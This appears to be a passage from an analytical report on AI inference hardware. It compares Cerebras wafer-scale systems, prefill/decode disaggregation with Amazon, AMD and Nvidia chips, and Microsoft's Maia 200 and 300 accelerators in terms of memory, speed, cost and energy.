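A model with a trillion parameters at one byte each takes up 1,000 gigabytes. At 44 gigabytes per wafer, its weights need at least 23 wafers, not counting the KV cache. Those wafers draw about 575 kilowatts. Four Rubin GPUs could hold the same weights with 152 gigabytes to spare. Storing each weight in half a byte cuts the minimum to 12 wafers or two GPUs.

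Mixture-of-experts models also have to keep all their weights in memory. They read only a fraction of those weights for any one token, but they may use different experts for the next token.

Cerebras also can't store the weights elsewhere and load them as needed, because the connection to the wafer carries only 150 gigabytes per second. Refilling one WSE-3 at that speed takes about 0.3 seconds, so a machine that did this for every token would write about three tokens per second. Faster connections are hard to add because all 84 rectangles printed on the wafer have to be identical. Any networking circuits added for the edge would also appear in the middle, where they would take space from cores and connect to nothing.

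Cerebras splits large models across wafers by layer, an arrangement called pipeline parallelism. For Llama 3 70B, a Meta model with 80 layers, it uses four wafers with about 20 layers on each. The first wafer runs a token through its layers and sends the results, called activations, to the second, and so on. The last wafer produces the next token, which goes back to the first. Activations are small, so they transfer quickly. If they consist of 8,192 two-byte numbers, sending them takes a tenth of a microsecond, plus a fixed delay of about 5 microseconds.

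The fixed delays add up as models grow. With 23 wafers they total 115 microseconds per token, which would limit the speed to about 8,700 tokens per second even if calculation took no time. The CS-4's direct links can reduce the total to 46 microseconds. Cerebras says this lets the CS-4 generate more than 1,000 tokens per second on models with over 50 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte per weight, such a model needs at least 569 wafers. Their delays alone total 1.1 milliseconds, which allows fewer than 900 passes per second. The claim can still be true with speculative decoding, which can produce more than one token per pass. Futurum Group's *Cerebras CS-4 Makes the Rack the New Chip* (2026) reports the same speed for models above 10 trillion parameters, where it is much easier to reach.

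A pipeline also needs many requests at once, because each request's current token is on only one wafer at a time. Keeping all 23 wafers busy takes at least 23 requests in progress, and each has its own KV cache in the same scarce SRAM. At about a third of a megabyte per token, as in the earlier example, the cache for a 100,000-token conversation takes 33 gigabytes, or three quarters of a wafer's SRAM. Twenty-three such conversations would need another 18 wafers. Cerebras can move caches to a separate server with 6 terabytes of ordinary memory, but loading a 33-gigabyte cache back takes about 0.2 seconds.

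Long conversations are common in programming, where an AI agent may read dozens of files before it writes anything. Xie, Nanos and Kan collected about 432,000 requests from coding tools and found a median length of about 96,000 tokens. Almost half exceeded 128,000 tokens, the most that Cerebras's public service then accepted. The sample may not represent all programmers, but it covers the kind of work for which Cerebras most often advertises its speed.

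Newer models reduce the problem by compressing their caches. In August, Xie and colleagues estimated that running DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model with 1.6 trillion parameters, with a context of up to a million tokens would take a minimum of about 20 Cerebras systems, or 40 to handle 256 requests at once. The larger installation would cost more than $20 million and draw a megawatt. That would be hard to justify for one model, except for a hyperscaler with enough traffic to keep the systems busy.

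Cerebras machines can run large models. In May 2026 the largest model in full production on Cerebras's public cloud had only 120 billion parameters. Later that month the company began serving the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.6 to business customers, and by August it was running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Memory limits now affect the cost of serving such models more than Cerebras's ability to serve them.

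### Measured speeds

The fairest comparisons use the same model on different machines, since a small model is fast on almost anything.

| Model | Date | Cerebras, tokens per second | GPU service, tokens per second | Cerebras's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | August and September 2025 | 3,000 (Cerebras's own figure) | 313 (Clarifai) | 9.6 times |
| Kimi K2.6 | May 2026 | 981 | About 146 (next-fastest GPU cloud) | 6.7 times |
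| gpt-oss-120b | 2026 | 1,652 | 681 (Eigen AI) | 2.4 times |

Artificial Analysis made all the measurements except the first Cerebras figure, which Cerebras announced when OpenAI released the model. The GPU result beside it comes from Clarifai (2025), whose service was among the fastest on GPUs at the time. The Kimi test is the best evidence for large models. VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion-parameter AI model* (2026) reports that Cerebras was 23 times as fast as the median provider in that test. The last row comes from Artificial Analysis's *gpt-oss-120B (low) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*.

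Cerebras's lead on gpt-oss-120b appears to have shrunk by three quarters in about a year. Some of that drop is probably real, because the best GPU services more than doubled their speed, but the rest may come from differences in testing. A company's launch figure usually reflects ideal conditions, while Artificial Analysis tests a public service that other customers are using. Its results also vary, and its *gpt-oss-120b (high) Benchmarking und Analyse von API-Anbietern* lists Cerebras at 1,851 tokens per second.

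A user's wait depends on prefill, the processing of the input, as well as on how fast the model generates text. Cerebras reports that for a request with 10,000 tokens of input, Kimi K2.6 delivered its full response in 5.6 seconds on Cerebras and 163.7 seconds on the service run by Moonshot, the model's maker. Moonshot's service took about 29 times as long, but it was not the fastest alternative to Cerebras.

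One of these comparisons includes Microsoft's own cloud, Azure. Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* measured how long 15 services took to complete an average task from its set of intelligence tests. Cerebras took 0.9 minutes and Azure took 3.8. Azure ranked fourth, behind Cerebras and two other companies that build specialized inference chips, so it was already fast for a general-purpose cloud.

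Buyers who want very fast decode can now also get it from Nvidia, which has an SRAM machine based on technology from the startup Groq. The Groq 3 LPX spreads 128 gigabytes of SRAM over 256 chips, almost as much as three Cerebras wafers hold. Nvidia reports that Artificial Analysis measured it at 3,431 tokens per second on Google's Gemma 4 31B with 100,000 tokens of input. Nvidia ran the machine in its own data center, and the model is small, so the result is weak evidence of how the LPX would compare with Cerebras on Kimi K2.6.

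### Cost and energy per token

Cerebras's speed is expensive. Artificial Analysis' *Cerebras* puts the cost of an average test task with gpt-oss-120b at $0.76. The same task cost about $0.07 on CoreWeave, a GPU cloud and the cheapest of the 15 services. Cerebras was at least five times as fast as CoreWeave and cost ten times as much. Cerebras has advertised 16 times the speed for less than twice the cost with this model, but it compared itself with the median GPU cloud instead of the cheapest.

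Prices include profit margins and can reflect what customers will pay for speed, so they are a weak guide to what the machines cost to run, but the hardware estimates support the same conclusion. In May, Xie and colleagues estimated that 24 CS-3s cost about as much as five racks of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs, the generation before Rubin. The Nvidia racks would have 100 terabytes of HBM in total, compared with about one terabyte of SRAM in the Cerebras systems. The GPUs could use that memory to run very large batches of work that can wait, such as summarizing a million documents overnight.

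The contrast is much the same per megawatt, where the wafers have about 100 times the bandwidth and the GPUs have almost 70 times the memory capacity. Nvidia's figures for a 100-megawatt site work out to 120 terabytes of memory per megawatt of Rubin GPUs, read at 8 petabytes per second. A megawatt runs about 40 WSE-3s, not counting their cooling, and together they have 1.8 terabytes of memory, read at 840 petabytes per second.

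Independent measurements of the energy Cerebras uses per token are hard to find, but the DeepSeek estimate allows a rough guess. If 40 systems together drawing a megawatt gave 256 users 1,000 tokens per second each, about the measured speed of Kimi K2.6, each token would take 3.9 joules. The CS-5 target of 3 million tokens per second per megawatt works out to 0.33 joules per token, about a twelfth as much. GPUs may use less energy per token than the CS-3 at low speeds and more at high ones. The 30-fold loss of output that Shan and colleagues measured means roughly 30 times the energy per token if the GPUs' power draw stays the same.

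Feldman acknowledged the tradeoff on the August earnings call, saying that GPUs achieve high throughput only at low speeds, while SRAM machines are extremely fast with moderate throughput, according to Zhitong Finance's *Cerebras Systems (CBRS.US) Q2 Conference Call*. Cerebras's main remedy is to leave prefill to GPUs. *Cerebras launches disaggregated inference* (Talpade, 2026) reports that this raised output per megawatt fivefold in one production test, which suggests that a CS-3 working alone uses much of its capacity on prefill.

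GPUs keep getting cheaper to use as well. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) found in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* that early Rubin racks delivered 5.4 times as much performance per megawatt and 5 times as much per dollar as GB200 racks on the model DeepSeek R1. A company that signs a multiyear contract for Cerebras capacity has to expect GPUs to improve during that time, though the contract may also let it move to newer Cerebras machines.

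Shan and colleagues also argue that an operator can switch GPUs between fast service and bulk work within hours as demand changes, while a Cerebras machine is a poor choice for bulk work and may sit idle if too few customers pay for speed. The Chinese companies Xiaomi and Z.ai already use TileRT to sell fast versions of their models on ordinary GPUs. TileRT is a serious alternative for a company with as many GPUs as Microsoft, but in August it supported only a few models and could handle just one request at a time on each group of eight GPUs. Using it to serve thousands of people at once would therefore tie up a very large number of GPUs.

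## Dividing a request between Cerebras and other chips

Cerebras has begun to hand prefill to other companies' chips to free its own systems for decode. In this arrangement, called disaggregated inference, one machine runs prefill and sends the KV cache over a network to another machine, which runs decode. A cloud provider that already owns GPUs can then add Cerebras systems without replacing the GPUs.

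### One request on two machines

Decode needs memory bandwidth, while prefill needs power-efficient arithmetic. Going by Nvidia's specifications and SemiAnalysis's estimate for the wafer, a megawatt of Rubin GPUs does about two and a half times as much 16-bit arithmetic as a megawatt of WSE-3s. At four bits it does more than 20 times as much.

Suppose the programmer from the earlier example pastes in 10,000 tokens of code. On a divided system, the request goes through these steps:

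1. A scheduler, the program that assigns requests to machines, looks for a stored cache that covers the start of the prompt. There may be one if the programmer asked about the same files a minute ago.
2. The scheduler picks a group of GPUs with a short queue and a Cerebras system with enough free memory for the cache.
3. The GPUs run prefill on the part of the prompt that has no cache yet.
4. Software copies the cache to the Cerebras system by remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which network hardware moves data between two machines' memories without involving their operating systems.
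5. The Cerebras system runs decode and sends the programmer each token as it appears.

The split also keeps new prompts from interrupting other people's answers. If one accelerator does both jobs, the programmer's prompt occupies it for 0.7 seconds, and everyone else's text can freeze for that long. Operators can shorten these pauses by processing the prompt in pieces, but then the programmer waits longer. With separate pools of machines, an operator can add prefill capacity when prompts get longer and decode capacity when answers get longer. GeekRadar's *NVIDIA and Cerebras split an AI answer between two machines* (2026) cites DistServe, a 2024 study showing that separating the stages helps a service meet its targets for the wait for the first token and the time between later ones at the same time.

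Microsoft could get some of this benefit from its GPUs alone. vLLM, an open-source inference project, reports in *Next-Level Inference* that separating the stages within a single server of eight AMD GPUs raised its goodput 2.5 times. Goodput counts only the work a service completes within its promised response times. Cerebras accepts the general point in *The GPU Is Being Split in Half* (2026), but argues that the largest gains come from using different hardware for each stage.

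### Moving the cache

The drawback is the time it takes to transfer the cache between chips. For the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, a coding agent's 100,000-token prompt produces a cache of about 33 gigabytes, or 328 kilobytes per token. A network link of 400 gigabits per second carries at most 50 gigabytes per second, so the transfer takes at least about 0.66 seconds.

That delay matters more when decode is fast. In the same time, a GPU service running at 100 tokens per second would generate 66 tokens, while a Cerebras system running at 1,000 tokens per second would generate 660, which is longer than many complete answers.

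Engineers can hide most of the delay by overlapping the transfer with prefill. Luu's *Disaggregated Inference, Part 2* calls this layer-wise streaming. The GPUs finish the first layer's keys and values before they start on the second layer, so they can send one layer's cache while they compute the next. If the network keeps up, only the last layer's cache is left to send when prefill ends. It is about 0.4 gigabytes and takes 8 milliseconds to send.

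In this example, an accelerator running at 2 quadrillion operations per second takes at least 70 microseconds to prefill each token, and the link carries that token's cache in 6.6 microseconds. One link could therefore serve about ten such accelerators. However, cache that arrives early takes up memory on the wafer before decode can start.

Reusing old caches saves more work, because it avoids some of the prefill as well as the transfer. A coding agent typically sends its whole history again at every step, with a little new material at the end. If the Cerebras system still holds the cache for 96,000 of the 100,000 tokens, the GPUs need to process and send only the other 4,000. But a wafer doesn't have room for many idle caches of this size. Moonshot AI's *Mooncake* describes how the system that serves the company's Kimi models keeps caches in a shared pool, spread across the ordinary memory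 and solid-state drives of many machines. With a cache from such a pool, the GPUs don't have to repeat the prefill, but the cache still has to be sent to the decode machine.

Agents add a further complication. The Cerebras system builds the cache for the model's answer as it decodes. The GPUs also need that cache at the next step, so the operator has to send it back to them or have them process the answer again as part of the new prompt.

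Another remedy is to shrink the cache. Its size halves if each number takes one byte instead of two. Model designers can also limit how many earlier tokens some layers attend to, an approach called sliding-window attention. *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026) reports that Amazon's new open model, Ergo, uses this approach in three of every four layers. If the example model did the same, with windows of 4,000 tokens, its cache would shrink by almost three quarters.

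| Method, for a 100,000-token prompt | Data left to send after prefill | Wait at 400 gigabits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Send the whole cache after prefill | 33 GB | 0.66 s |
| Store one byte per number | 16 GB | 0.33 s |
| Use 4,000-token windows in three of four layers | 9.2 GB | 0.18 s |
| Reuse the cache for the first 96,000 tokens | 1.3 GB | 0.03 s |
| Stream the cache layer by layer | 0.4 GB | 0.01 s |

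An operator can combine these methods and also spread the transfer over several links. If eight GPUs shared the prefill and each sent its part over its own link, even the first method would take only 0.08 seconds. These times are best cases, because the cache has to wait if other traffic crowds the network or the decode machines are all busy.

Splitting a request also makes the software harder to run. AMD's *PD disaggregation*, a guide for engineers, warns that transfers between servers need care and fail if the two ends use mismatched network devices. Cerebras engineers say in the summary of their talk at QCon San Francisco, a software conference, that the split turns inference into "a fundamentally distributed systems problem".

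### Pairings with Amazon, AMD and Nvidia

By early December 2026 Cerebras had announced three partners for prefill.

| Prefill hardware | Announced | Status in early December 2026 | Evidence for the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Trainium | 13 March 2026 | Expected on Amazon Bedrock in the first quarter of 2027 | A forecast of five times the capacity |
| AMD Instinct GPUs | 23 July 2026 | In production in Cerebras's cloud by 17 November | A measurement of five times the throughput per megawatt |
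| Nvidia GB300 racks | 1 December 2026 | First installations at customers' sites; due in Cerebras's cloud by the end of the year | No figures published |

In Amazon's version, its own Trainium chips run prefill and send the cache to the Cerebras systems over Elastic Fabric Adapter, Amazon's data center network. In March, Amazon (2026) said this would launch "in the next couple of months", but by August Cerebras expected it in the first quarter of 2027. Neither company has explained the delay, though they signed their definitive agreement only in June.

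Amazon has since introduced its own decode chip. On 1 December it released a limited preview of Trainium3SR, which runs prefill on a Trainium3 chip and decode on a new SRAM chip. *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference* (Dotson, 2026) reports that Ergo generates 400 tokens per second on Trainium3 alone and up to 2,200 on the two chips together. Amazon could therefore have two fast decode machines, its own and Cerebras's, by the time the Cerebras service opens.

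Cerebras has confirmed production use of only one partner's chips, AMD's. Helios, AMD's newest rack of GPUs, was originally meant to run prefill in Cerebras's data centers in the second half of 2026. Talpade said on 17 November that a version with AMD Instinct GPUs was serving customers but did not mention Helios, so the first installation may use older AMD hardware.

The Nvidia version uses GB300 NVL72 racks, each with 72 GPUs. Nvidia's open-source Dynamo software schedules the requests. According to Voltgrid News' *Cerebras-NVIDIA Collaboration* (2026), it routes them toward machines that already hold a useful cache and moves caches between faster and cheaper kinds of memory. Cerebras's transfer program, KVPortal, runs on the Nvidia GPUs and sends the cache over Ethernet. For 2027, the companies plan versions with Rubin GPUs and with the CS-4 and CS-5.

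Nvidia competes with Cerebras in decode through its Groq 3 LPX, which works alongside its Rubin racks. Nvidia may have agreed to the partnership because every Cerebras system that needs another chip for prefill gives customers a reason to buy GPUs. The LPX is an obvious alternative to Cerebras for a cloud company, which probably uses Nvidia as a supplier already.

### Five times more tokens per megawatt

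Cerebras has used "five times" to describe several different gains. In March, Cerebras (2026) promised that pairing its systems with Trainium would provide five times the high-speed capacity "in the same hardware footprint". In July, AMD (2026) promised that pairing Helios with Cerebras would produce up to five times as many tokens per second per watt. A footnote explains that the two companies had modeled this result for Kimi K2.6, comparing the combined system with Cerebras alone at a similar speed for each user. The first measurement came in November.

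Talpade's measurement comes from Saturday, 14 November, on a service running gpt-oss-120b that many customers share in Cerebras's cloud. Over about four hours, Cerebras compared the service's throughput per megawatt before and after switching on the AMD GPUs. That figure rose to five times its earlier level, and Talpade reports no loss in generation speed.

The baseline was a group of CS-3s doing both stages, so the result shows that CS-3s with GPUs do much better than CS-3s alone, but not that the combination beats GPUs alone. Press coverage has sometimes omitted this distinction. For instance, SiliconANGLE's *Disaggregated AI inference with Cerebras and AMD* (2026) gives the July figure as a gain over "existing solutions".

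Critics also objected to the choice of model in July. TechRadar's *Nvidia paid $20 billion for SRAM decode* points out that Kimi K2.6 takes up about 500 gigabytes, so Cerebras needs around a dozen wafers just to hold it, which makes it close to the least favorable case for using Cerebras alone. The November test partly answers this objection, because it still showed a fivefold gain with gpt-oss-120b, which needs about 60 gigabytes at half a byte per weight and could fit on two wafers.

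A simple model shows what a gain of this size requires. Let p be the share of a CS-3's electricity that goes to prefill when it does both jobs, and let r be the number of times more efficient the GPUs are at prefill. Then:

gain per megawatt = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p ÷ r)

A fivefold gain would require prefill to take 80% of the CS-3s' electricity even if the GPUs used none. The GPUs must also be more than five times as efficient at prefill as the CS-3s, which is plausible if they calculate with four-bit numbers but hard to believe if they use 16-bit ones. The model leaves out the SRAM that moving prefill elsewhere may free for more users' caches, so the true requirements could be somewhat lower.

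If the GPUs are ten times as efficient, the gain depends on the workload as follows:

| Prefill's share of electricity on Cerebras alone | Gain per megawatt from adding GPUs |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times |
| 89% | 5 times |

The November workload must have been near the bottom of this table. Talpade doesn't give the length of the prompts or answers, the number of GPUs or the absolute output, so nobody outside Cerebras can tell how typical the workload was. The result of a before-and-after test also reflects any change in traffic. If more requests arrived later in the afternoon, the machines would have been busier, which would also have raised output per megawatt. This could explain some of the fivefold jump but is unlikely to explain most of it.

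I would not apply the figure to the Nvidia version. As GeekRadar notes, Nvidia and Cerebras have not published an equivalent result for it or said how many GPUs each Cerebras system needs.

### Where the split gains little

The GPUs do little work when a short question needs a long answer. If someone requests a proof with a 200-token prompt and the model generates 10,000 tokens of reasoning, nearly all the work is decode, and the gain is close to that in the top row of the table. Coding agents fall in between. Their prompts are very long, but if the operator reuses caches well, most of each prompt needs no new prefill.

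When the prompt is long and the answer is short, dividing the request helps the operator a lot, but the user may not notice. Suppose a model reads a 100,000-token report and writes a 200-token summary. At this length, comparing each token with all the earlier ones roughly doubles the arithmetic, so prefill takes about 1.7 seconds on eight of the accelerators assumed earlier. Decode then takes 2 seconds at 100 tokens per second or 0.2 seconds at 1,000, so the faster decode cuts the total wait only from 3.7 seconds to 1.9, before counting the transfer.

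Unpredictable traffic is also a problem. Suppose an operator has matched its GPUs to its Cerebras systems, and prompts become twice as long. The GPUs can then handle only half as many requests, so half of the Cerebras capacity sits idle until the operator adds GPUs. In its March announcement, Cerebras recommended the split for "large, stable workloads" and said that most customers have a mix of workloads for which running both stages on one machine "is still ideal". It expected most customers to want both options.

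A hyperscaler is better placed than most customers to avoid this because it has enough traffic to smooth out changes in the mix and can move GPUs between jobs. NVIDIA (2026) presents this flexibility as a feature of its design, which lets operators shift GPUs between prefill for Cerebras systems and unrelated work as demand changes.

### What this offers a cloud that owns GPUs

Dividing requests could greatly reduce the number of Cerebras systems that a cloud needs. Voltgrid News reports that a CS-3 draws up to 27 kilowatts, so a company that needed 10 megawatts of CS-3s for fast inference would run about 370 of them. If the fivefold gain held for its traffic, 2 megawatts would be enough. Five GB300 racks, which the company might already own, would use a third of that power at 135 kilowatts each, and the rest would run about 50 CS-3s.

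Microsoft would keep using its other GPUs for work that doesn't need high speed. Dividing requests also weakens the objection that Cerebras systems may sit idle, because Microsoft would own far fewer of them and could return the GPUs that share those requests to ordinary use.

Cerebras sells the design either as a complete software package or as a decode-only kit that lets partners keep their own scheduler and prefill software. Talpade recommends the kit for partners that want control. In principle, Microsoft could use the kit with its Nvidia or AMD GPUs, or perhaps with its own Maia chips.

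No report or company statement published by early December says that Microsoft will divide requests between Cerebras and other chips. In March, Cerebras named Azure among the clouds moving toward disaggregated inference but didn't say Azure would use Cerebras systems for it. Talpade's list of partners with early access, published about a month after Microsoft signed, includes AWS and three smaller companies, Fireworks AI, Gimlet Labs and General Compute, but not Microsoft. Nvidia and Cerebras have not named the customers that are already installing their joint system.

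Whether Microsoft could use its own GPUs for prefill depends largely on where the Cerebras systems are. The reference designs put both kinds of machine in one cluster because the cache has to cross the network for every request. If Microsoft installs Cerebras systems in Azure data centers, its GPUs can run prefill beside them. It is somewhat more likely that Cerebras will host the systems in its own buildings, and sending 33-gigabyte caches there from Azure would be slow and expensive. In that case, Cerebras would probably supply the prefill chips itself, as it already does with AMD chips, and Microsoft would rent the whole service.

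## Microsoft's own Maia accelerators

Microsoft also designs its own inference accelerators, called Maia. It announced the newest, Maia 300, on 12 October 2026, the same month it signed with Cerebras, and said Maia would become the main hardware for running AI in its own products. Either Cerebras machines do something Maia doesn't, or Maia is falling short.

### From Maia 100 to Maia 300

Microsoft introduced its first chip, Maia 100, at its Ignite conference in November 2023. SemiAnalysis wrote at the time that most of Microsoft's AI infrastructure would still use Nvidia GPUs in the medium term. Nvidia GPUs still handled most of Microsoft's inference in October 2026, according to the Sina Finance news item *微软准备在数据中心大规模部署自研芯片 规模达数吉瓦* (2026). It also reports that Amazon and Google began designing chips earlier and that observers consider them ahead.

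Microsoft launched Maia 200, its second Maia chip, 26 months after the first. The company said in its 26 January launch post, *Maia 200* (2026), that it had installed the chip near Des Moines, Iowa, and would add a site near Phoenix, Arizona. By October, Maia 200 was also running in Europe and Australia, according to The Straits Times' *Microsoft bets on home-grown AI chip to challenge Nvidia* (2026).

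The rollout seems to have been slower than the launch post suggested. In late August, ServeTheHome's *Microsoft's Maia 200 AI Accelerator at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) still described Microsoft as "preparing to deploy" the chip, though the wording may be loose because this was live coverage of a conference talk. The services using the chip are better evidence. In January, Microsoft said Maia 200 would lower costs for Microsoft 365 Copilot and for Foundry, its service for businesses that build on AI models. Peddie (2026), in *Microsoft builds Maia 300 for inference*, reports that by October Maia 200 was running Copilot and supporting MAI, Microsoft's in-house model team, with Foundry and GitHub Copilot due to follow by the end of the year. The chip runs OpenAI's models, Microsoft's own and open-source ones.

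Maia 300 is due to enter production use in 2027, but Microsoft has not named a quarter. The Express Tribune's *Microsoft plans huge deployment of its own AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report, says the company may install more than a million of them that year for its internal AI services. Microsoft has not named any outside customers for the chip or said what share of its AI work Maia will handle.

Cerebras can't replace Maia as a source of bulk capacity, because by the end of 2027 it may have only about 200 megawatts for customers other than OpenAI. A rack of 96 Maia 300s draws up to 167 kilowatts, so a million chips would need about 1.7 gigawatts. Even a quarter of the Maia chips Microsoft plans to install would draw more than twice as much power as Cerebras may have available.

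### How the chips work

Maia 200 is the chip now in service. TSMC makes it on a 3-nanometer process, and it draws up to 750 watts. It has 216 gigabytes of HBM, which it reads at 7 terabytes per second.

Microsoft designed Maia 200 for arithmetic on low-precision numbers, which take up less memory and need simpler circuits. The chip performs about 10 quadrillion operations per second on four-bit numbers, 5 quadrillion on eight-bit and 1.3 quadrillion on 16-bit. According to Signal65's *Azure Maia 200 and the New Era of Hyperscaler Inference Silicon* (2026), Google's seventh-generation TPU is almost twice as fast as Maia 200 at 16 bits but less than half as fast at four bits. Sixteen-bit arithmetic matters more for training, so Microsoft gave up flexibility to make inference cheaper.

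Maia 200 also has 272 megabytes of SRAM. Dighe and Levin (2026), in *Deep dive into the Maia 200 architecture*, explain that software decides what to keep there. The SRAM can hold intermediate results until the next step of the calculation needs them, so the chip doesn't have to fetch them from HBM. It's far too small for a model's weights, since 100 gigabytes of weights would fill the SRAM of 368 chips.

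NAND Research's *Microsoft Azure Maia 200* reports that Maia 100 had about 500 megabytes of on-chip memory and that total SRAM bandwidth fell by about 60% in the second generation. HBM capacity rose from 64 to 216 gigabytes. Microsoft thus moved away from the Cerebras approach, trading some very fast memory for a lot of slower memory.

Four Maia 200s share a tray and connect directly to one another, which speeds up the exchange of partial results. An Ethernet network connects up to 6,144 chips across trays. The racks follow the same power and mechanical standards as Azure's GPU racks and can go into data centers with either air or liquid cooling. Azure can schedule work on Maia with the software it uses for GPUs, and developers can write for the chip in PyTorch, the usual framework for AI models. Adding Maia to an existing Azure building is therefore much simpler than adding CS-3s, which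 may need chillers.

Maia 300 keeps the general design but has much more memory bandwidth. Its processor combines several smaller pieces of silicon, called chiplets, in one package. Deutscher (2026), in *Microsoft debuts multichiplet Maia 300 inference accelerator*, describes four computing chiplets made on TSMC's 2-nanometer process, with eight stacks of HBM beside them. Each chiplet uses the nearest stack where possible, because data takes longer to cross the package. The chip has 288 gigabytes of HBM and reads it at 18 terabytes per second.

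It can also store weights in fewer than three bits each and convert them to a wider format just before the calculation. Microsoft hardware executives Borkar and Dighe (2026) argue in *Deep dive into Azure Maia 300 architecture* (quoted in Deutscher) that narrower formats allow larger models, longer contexts and more simultaneous sessions for the same power. Narrower formats also raise the bandwidth ceiling for one user, but a model may become less accurate as its weights lose precision.

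Microsoft says a Maia 300 rack produces up to seven times as many tokens as a Maia 200 rack. It holds twice as many chips, each with about 2.5 times the bandwidth, which accounts for a factor of five. Peddie puts the increase in arithmetic at no more than 36%. Most of the improvement should therefore be in decode, the stage in which Cerebras specializes.

### What Microsoft claims about cost

Microsoft bases its case for Maia on cost and energy, but its comparisons leave out a lot.

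| Claim | Compared with | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Maia 200: 30% better performance per dollar | The newest hardware in Microsoft's fleet | January 2026 |
| Maia 200: up to 1.7 times the output per watt | "Leading GPU-based systems," on AI features in Teams and Copilot | October 2026 |
| Maia 300: 40% more tokens per megawatt | "Leading GPU-based systems" | October 2026 |
| Maia 300: more than 2.5 times the performance per watt | Maia 200 | October 2026 |

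The first claim means a token costs about 23% less on Maia 200 than on the other hardware. Microsoft didn't name that hardware, which was presumably a recent Nvidia or AMD GPU. It also didn't give the speed for each user, which strongly affects the cost per token, as the batching example showed.

Microsoft's energy claims are hard to reconcile unless the comparison changed. If Maia 200 produces 1.7 times as much per watt as the GPUs, and Maia 300 produces 2.5 times as much per watt as Maia 200, Maia 300 should produce 4.25 times as much per watt as those GPUs. Microsoft claims only 1.4 times as much. It may have chosen newer GPUs for the second comparison, or a workload that suits Maia less well.

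The ranking could depend on which GPU Microsoft used for comparison. If its 1.7 figure was relative to GB200s, Maia 300's 4.25-fold gain would be about a fifth below the 5.4-fold gain over GB200s that Ibarra and colleagues measured for Rubin. These figures come from different workloads, so they aren't enough to rank the two systems. InfoQ's *Microsoft Commits Maia to Multi-Gigawatt Inference, and Its Efficiency Metric Draws Questions* (2026) reports that practitioners have also questioned the tokens-per-watt claim.

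Microsoft knows its own costs, though, and a plan to install a million chips suggests it believes the savings are real. Microsoft doesn't pay Nvidia's profit margin on a Maia chip, so Maia could be cheaper per token even if it used slightly more electricity.

### How fast Maia can be

The bandwidth ceiling from the earlier example, with 100 billion one-byte weights per token, puts Maia 300 beside Nvidia's Rubin.

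| | Maia 200 | Maia 300 | Nvidia Rubin | Cerebras WSE-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 216 GB of HBM | 288 GB of HBM | 288 GB of HBM | 44 GB of SRAM |
| Memory bandwidth | 7 TB/s | 18 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s | 21,000 TB/s |
| Ceiling for one user, tokens per second | 70 | 180 | 192 | 78,000, limited by arithmetic |

Deutscher puts Maia 300's bandwidth about 20% below Rubin's. Using Nvidia's figure for Rubin, the gap is 6%. Storing each weight in half a byte would double the speed ceilings of all three HBM chips, raising Maia 300's to 360 tokens per second.

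A megawatt of Maia 300 racks, not counting the building's cooling, has about 166 terabytes of memory and about 10 petabytes per second of memory bandwidth. A megawatt of WSE-3s has about 80 times that bandwidth but only about one-ninetieth of the capacity. Like a GPU, Maia therefore gets its low cost per token from large batches.

Microsoft could make Maia faster for each user by spreading a model over more chips. With the 0.8 milliseconds per token assumed earlier for exchanges between chips, the best possible speeds are:

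| Maia 300s sharing the model | Reading weights | Exchanging results | Tokens per second for one user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.56 ms | None | 180 |
| 4 | 1.39 ms | 0.8 ms | 457 |
| 16 | 0.35 ms | 0.8 ms | 872 |
| 96 | 0.06 ms | 0.8 ms | 1,166 |

A full Maia rack could in theory match the 981 tokens per second that Artificial Analysis measured for Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras. But going from 16 chips to 96 takes six times the hardware and increases speed by only a third, and real systems run well below their theoretical maximum. Maia can probably serve a moderately fast tier at a reasonable cost, but at around 1,000 tokens per second it would use a lot of expensive hardware to serve few people.

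### Could Maia do prefill for Cerebras?

Microsoft has designed Maia 300 to run both prefill and decode, with a separate group of chips for each. The KV cache moves between the groups over Maia's own network. No company statement or report published by early December describes Maia running prefill for another chip's decode.

On paper, Maia would be well suited to running prefill alongside Cerebras systems. Microsoft's figures for the two Maia generations imply that a Maia 200 rack draws about 60 kilowatts, so a megawatt would run about 800 chips. Those chips would do about 13 times as much arithmetic at 4 bits as a megawatt of WSE-3s does at 16 bits. With both at 16 bits, they would do only about 1.6 times as much, so the benefit would depend on running prefill at low precision.

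Maia's network and Cerebras's cache transfers with Nvidia GPUs both use Ethernet, but Maia's network runs Microsoft's own protocol on top. To send the cache, Microsoft's engineers would need new software to connect that protocol to a Cerebras system, perhaps using the decode-only kit. Even then, the pairing would be practical only if both machines were in the same data center.

### Whether the deal reflects badly on Maia

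Microsoft may have made the Cerebras deal to provide its fastest service, while using Maia for high volume at low cost. In January, nine months before the deal, Dighe and Levin wrote that interactive assistants need quick responses while bulk summarization needs low cost, and that this calls for "a portfolio approach" to infrastructure. The launch post also described Maia 200 as part of a "heterogenous" fleet. Both statements probably referred mainly to GPUs, so they show that Microsoft planned to keep using outside chips but not that it planned to buy from Cerebras.

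Microsoft's main performance claims for Maia in its January and October announcements concern output per rack, per dollar or per watt. In a Reuters report carried by The Express Tribune, Rani Borkar, who runs Azure's hardware group, summed up Maia 300 as "more intelligence for every watt, every dollar, and every byte of memory." Cerebras, by contrast, leads with tokens per second for one user.

The two machines would still compete for some of the same work. Microsoft is aiming Maia 300 at long-document reasoning, chats that need quick replies, and agents, and it plans to run GitHub Copilot on Maia 200. Coding agents are also the market Cerebras advertises to most. To divide the work, Microsoft would therefore have to split requests within a service by speed and price, sending most to Maia and a few to Cerebras at a premium.

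Microsoft may have turned to Cerebras because Maia is late, scarce or unsuited to the work, and there is some evidence for all three. The second Maia chip came more than two years after the first, Foundry was still waiting for it in October, and most of Microsoft's inference still ran on Nvidia GPUs. Maia 300's start date is given only as 2027, while Cerebras expects revenue from Microsoft by March.

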